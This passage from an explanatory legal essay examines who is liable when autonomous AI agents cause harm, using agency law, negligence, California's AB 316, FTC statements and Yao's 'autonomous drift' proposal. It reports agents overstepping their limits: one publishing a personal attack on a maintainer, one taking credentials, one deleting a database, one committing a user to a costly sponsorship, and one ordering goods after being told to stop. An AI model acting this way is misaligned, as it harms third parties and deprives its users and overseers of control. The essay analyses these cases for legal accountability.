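The agent's authority matters less when the person harmed never agreed to anything. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a February 2026 incident in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator had given it wide freedom and reportedly did not review the post. The maintainer had no contract to enforce or escape, so the issue was who should answer for the damage to the maintainer's reputation.

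Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit while doing assigned work, even if the employer took every care. Under section 7.07, this liability ends when an employee follows an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer at all. Software is not an employee, because an employee is a kind of legal agent and software is not one. If courts applied the rule to software by analogy, liability would be very broad, because software rarely acts for purposes of its own.

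Negligence requires carelessness, such as giving an agent more access than it needs, ignoring signs of trouble, or failing to stop the agent after learning what it is doing. It also depends partly on what people knew beforehand. Anthropic had reported that its model sometimes took credentials without permission, so the developer and any customer who had read the report would find it harder to call a deletion like the one at PocketOS unforeseeable.

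Product liability covers defective designs and missing warnings. Competition Policy International reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on this theory. Product liability fits the bakery's case poorly, because courts generally confine it to injuries and damaged property and leave purely financial losses to contract. Competition Policy International also describes a case in which a court let job applicants' discrimination claims against the software company Workday proceed on an agency theory. If a vendor can be the legal agent of the businesses it serves, claimants would have a company with assets to sue in place of the software.

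#### California's statute and the FTC

Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the signing of AB 316, which added the section. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

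The statute therefore prevents everyone from blaming the software but does not determine which person or company is liable. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent decided to order flour, but it can argue that the owner left the schedule switched on. The statute also may not affect a supplier's ordinary claim for the price of goods, since it applies where a plaintiff alleges that AI caused a harm.

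Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a similar position. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he argued that existing law should be tried before Congress writes more. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, Ferguson objected to language that treats AI agents like people because it can shield companies. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, Ferguson said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) describes his remarks as a warning to businesses that use agents.

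Ferguson's comparison covers the easy case, in which a tool does what it is told, but the bakery's agent ordered flour after its owner had told it to stop. The comparison also does not settle how to divide responsibility between a user and a developer. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed penalising a company just because other people could use its AI writing tool to fake reviews. By the end of September 2026 the FTC was investigating the developers themselves. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the investigation as an industry-wide inquiry into dangers to consumers.

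Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan expects this to become a standard in practice, with companies needing logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and which limits the system enforced. A bakery would want the same records, although the FTC is unlikely to investigate a single flour order.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules and Congress is drafting bills, while experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents. One reason it may not, which Zweifel-Keegan takes from Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, is that the main federal hacking law applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally, which is difficult to show if nobody intended what the agent did.

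#### Yao's proposal

Yao would divide responsibility according to how the user's plan and the agent's actions fitted together, using the agent's log as the main evidence. A court would ask four things about the particular step that caused the harm:

1. Does the log contain a goal that a person set?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions?
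4. Was it high-risk, for instance irreversible or legally binding, and taken without confirmation?

Yao calls a step "autonomous drift" if no chain connects it to the user's goal, or if the agent has taken up a new aim of its own. This follows the old distinction between an employee's detour, a small departure from the job, and a frolic, for which the employer is not responsible. Yao would release the user from all liability for drift and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

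If the agent's step serves the user's goal by a means the user never approved, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor for a result is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a talk or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao would hold the company responsible for letting the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, and would increase Heyneman's share of the loss only if he had knowingly given the agent broad power to spend.

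The proposal answers Chesterman's worry that the deployer escapes liability when software goes furthest astray, because a developer takes the deployer's place. But the comparisons with human workers are strained. Unlike software, an employee on a frolic or a careless contractor can be sued personally, so the victim still has someone to sue if the employer is not liable. The contractor rule also concerns wrongs such as negligence rather than contracts. A contractor with authority to buy flour binds the customer just as an employee would, so whether Heyneman owed the sponsorship fee depends on the agent's authority. The organisers seem to have had little evidence of that authority except the agent's word. They still threatened to bar him from the event, and he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

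Fewer actions would also count as drift under Yao's test than the name suggests. The PocketOS agent deleted a database to get past a login problem, so the deletion was connected to its task, even though it was a foolish choice. The 10:30 flour order serves the bakery's original goal even more directly. Neither looks like drift, so the developer would not be strictly liable for either on that ground.

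Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard may be more useful than the categories. It would require developers to build in confirmation before high-risk acts, accurate signs of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the log was missing or selective, a court could presume that the missing records were unfavorable to whoever controlled it. A user who knowingly switched on an autonomous mode would bear more of the fault, but the developer would still have to provide some safeguards.

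### Placing the $600

The table shows how current American law applies to the 10:30 order. It assumes that the supplier's belief in the agent's authority was reasonable unless the owner had warned the supplier.

| What the owner did | Who bears the $600 | Could a human buyer have had to pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked at 10:05 and told no supplier | The owner | Yes, if the buyer had notice |
| Pressed a stop button at 10:05, which failed | The owner, with a possible claim against the developer | Yes, if the buyer had notice |
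| Waited until 10:45 to revoke | The owner | No |
| Told the supplier at 10:10 and refused the flour | The supplier | No |
| Told the supplier at 10:10 but knowingly kept the flour and resold it for $1,400 | The owner | Perhaps, if the owner kept it only to limit a loss |

In the simplest version, the owner loses $600 because there is no human buyer to recover it from. A human buyer who ignored the 10:05 message would have had to repay it.

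If the owner delayed in stopping the agent, the owner bears the loss, whether the agent is software or a person. Suppose the ovens broke at eight, no record available to the agent showed it, and the owner sent the stop message at 10:45. The agent still had actual authority at 10:30, so the owner owes the money and could not have recovered it from a human buyer either.

If the owner had told the supplier at 10:10 that the agent had lost its authority, it would not matter that the agent is software. The order would not bind the owner, and the supplier could not complain that the agent had implicitly promised it had authority. Part of the supplier's $600 loss is profit it had no right to expect. If the flour cost it $1,500, it is out of pocket by only $100. A supplier that could prove only estoppel might also be limited to its out-of-pocket loss, since Rasmusen notes that estoppel recovers the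 cost of goods, not their price.

The failed stop button is the hardest case. Suppose the developer's service received the command at 10:05 and displayed "stopped", but the schedule ran anyway. The supplier did not know about the command, so the owner owes it $600. The developer could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost, and its false message gave the owner a reason not to phone anyone. On Rasmusen's principle, the developer should reimburse the owner in full.

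The owner may get much less. A negligence claim faces the general rule against recovering purely financial losses, so a claim under the contract with the developer is the better option, particularly if the developer promised that the button would work. If the bakery pays $20 a month and the contract has a cap like the one in OpenAI's 2024 terms, then after a year or more as a customer it could recover at most $240 and would bear the remaining $360. After only three months, the cap would be $100 and the bakery would bear $500.

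The answer changes again if the screen showed an error at 10:06 and the owner ignored it. The owner then had 24 minutes to call the supplier, and a court that could divide the loss would probably leave a good part of it with the bakery. Either way, the owner needs proof of what the screen showed. The developer holds the log, so the owner should take a screenshot before closing the app and ask the developer in writing to preserve its records.
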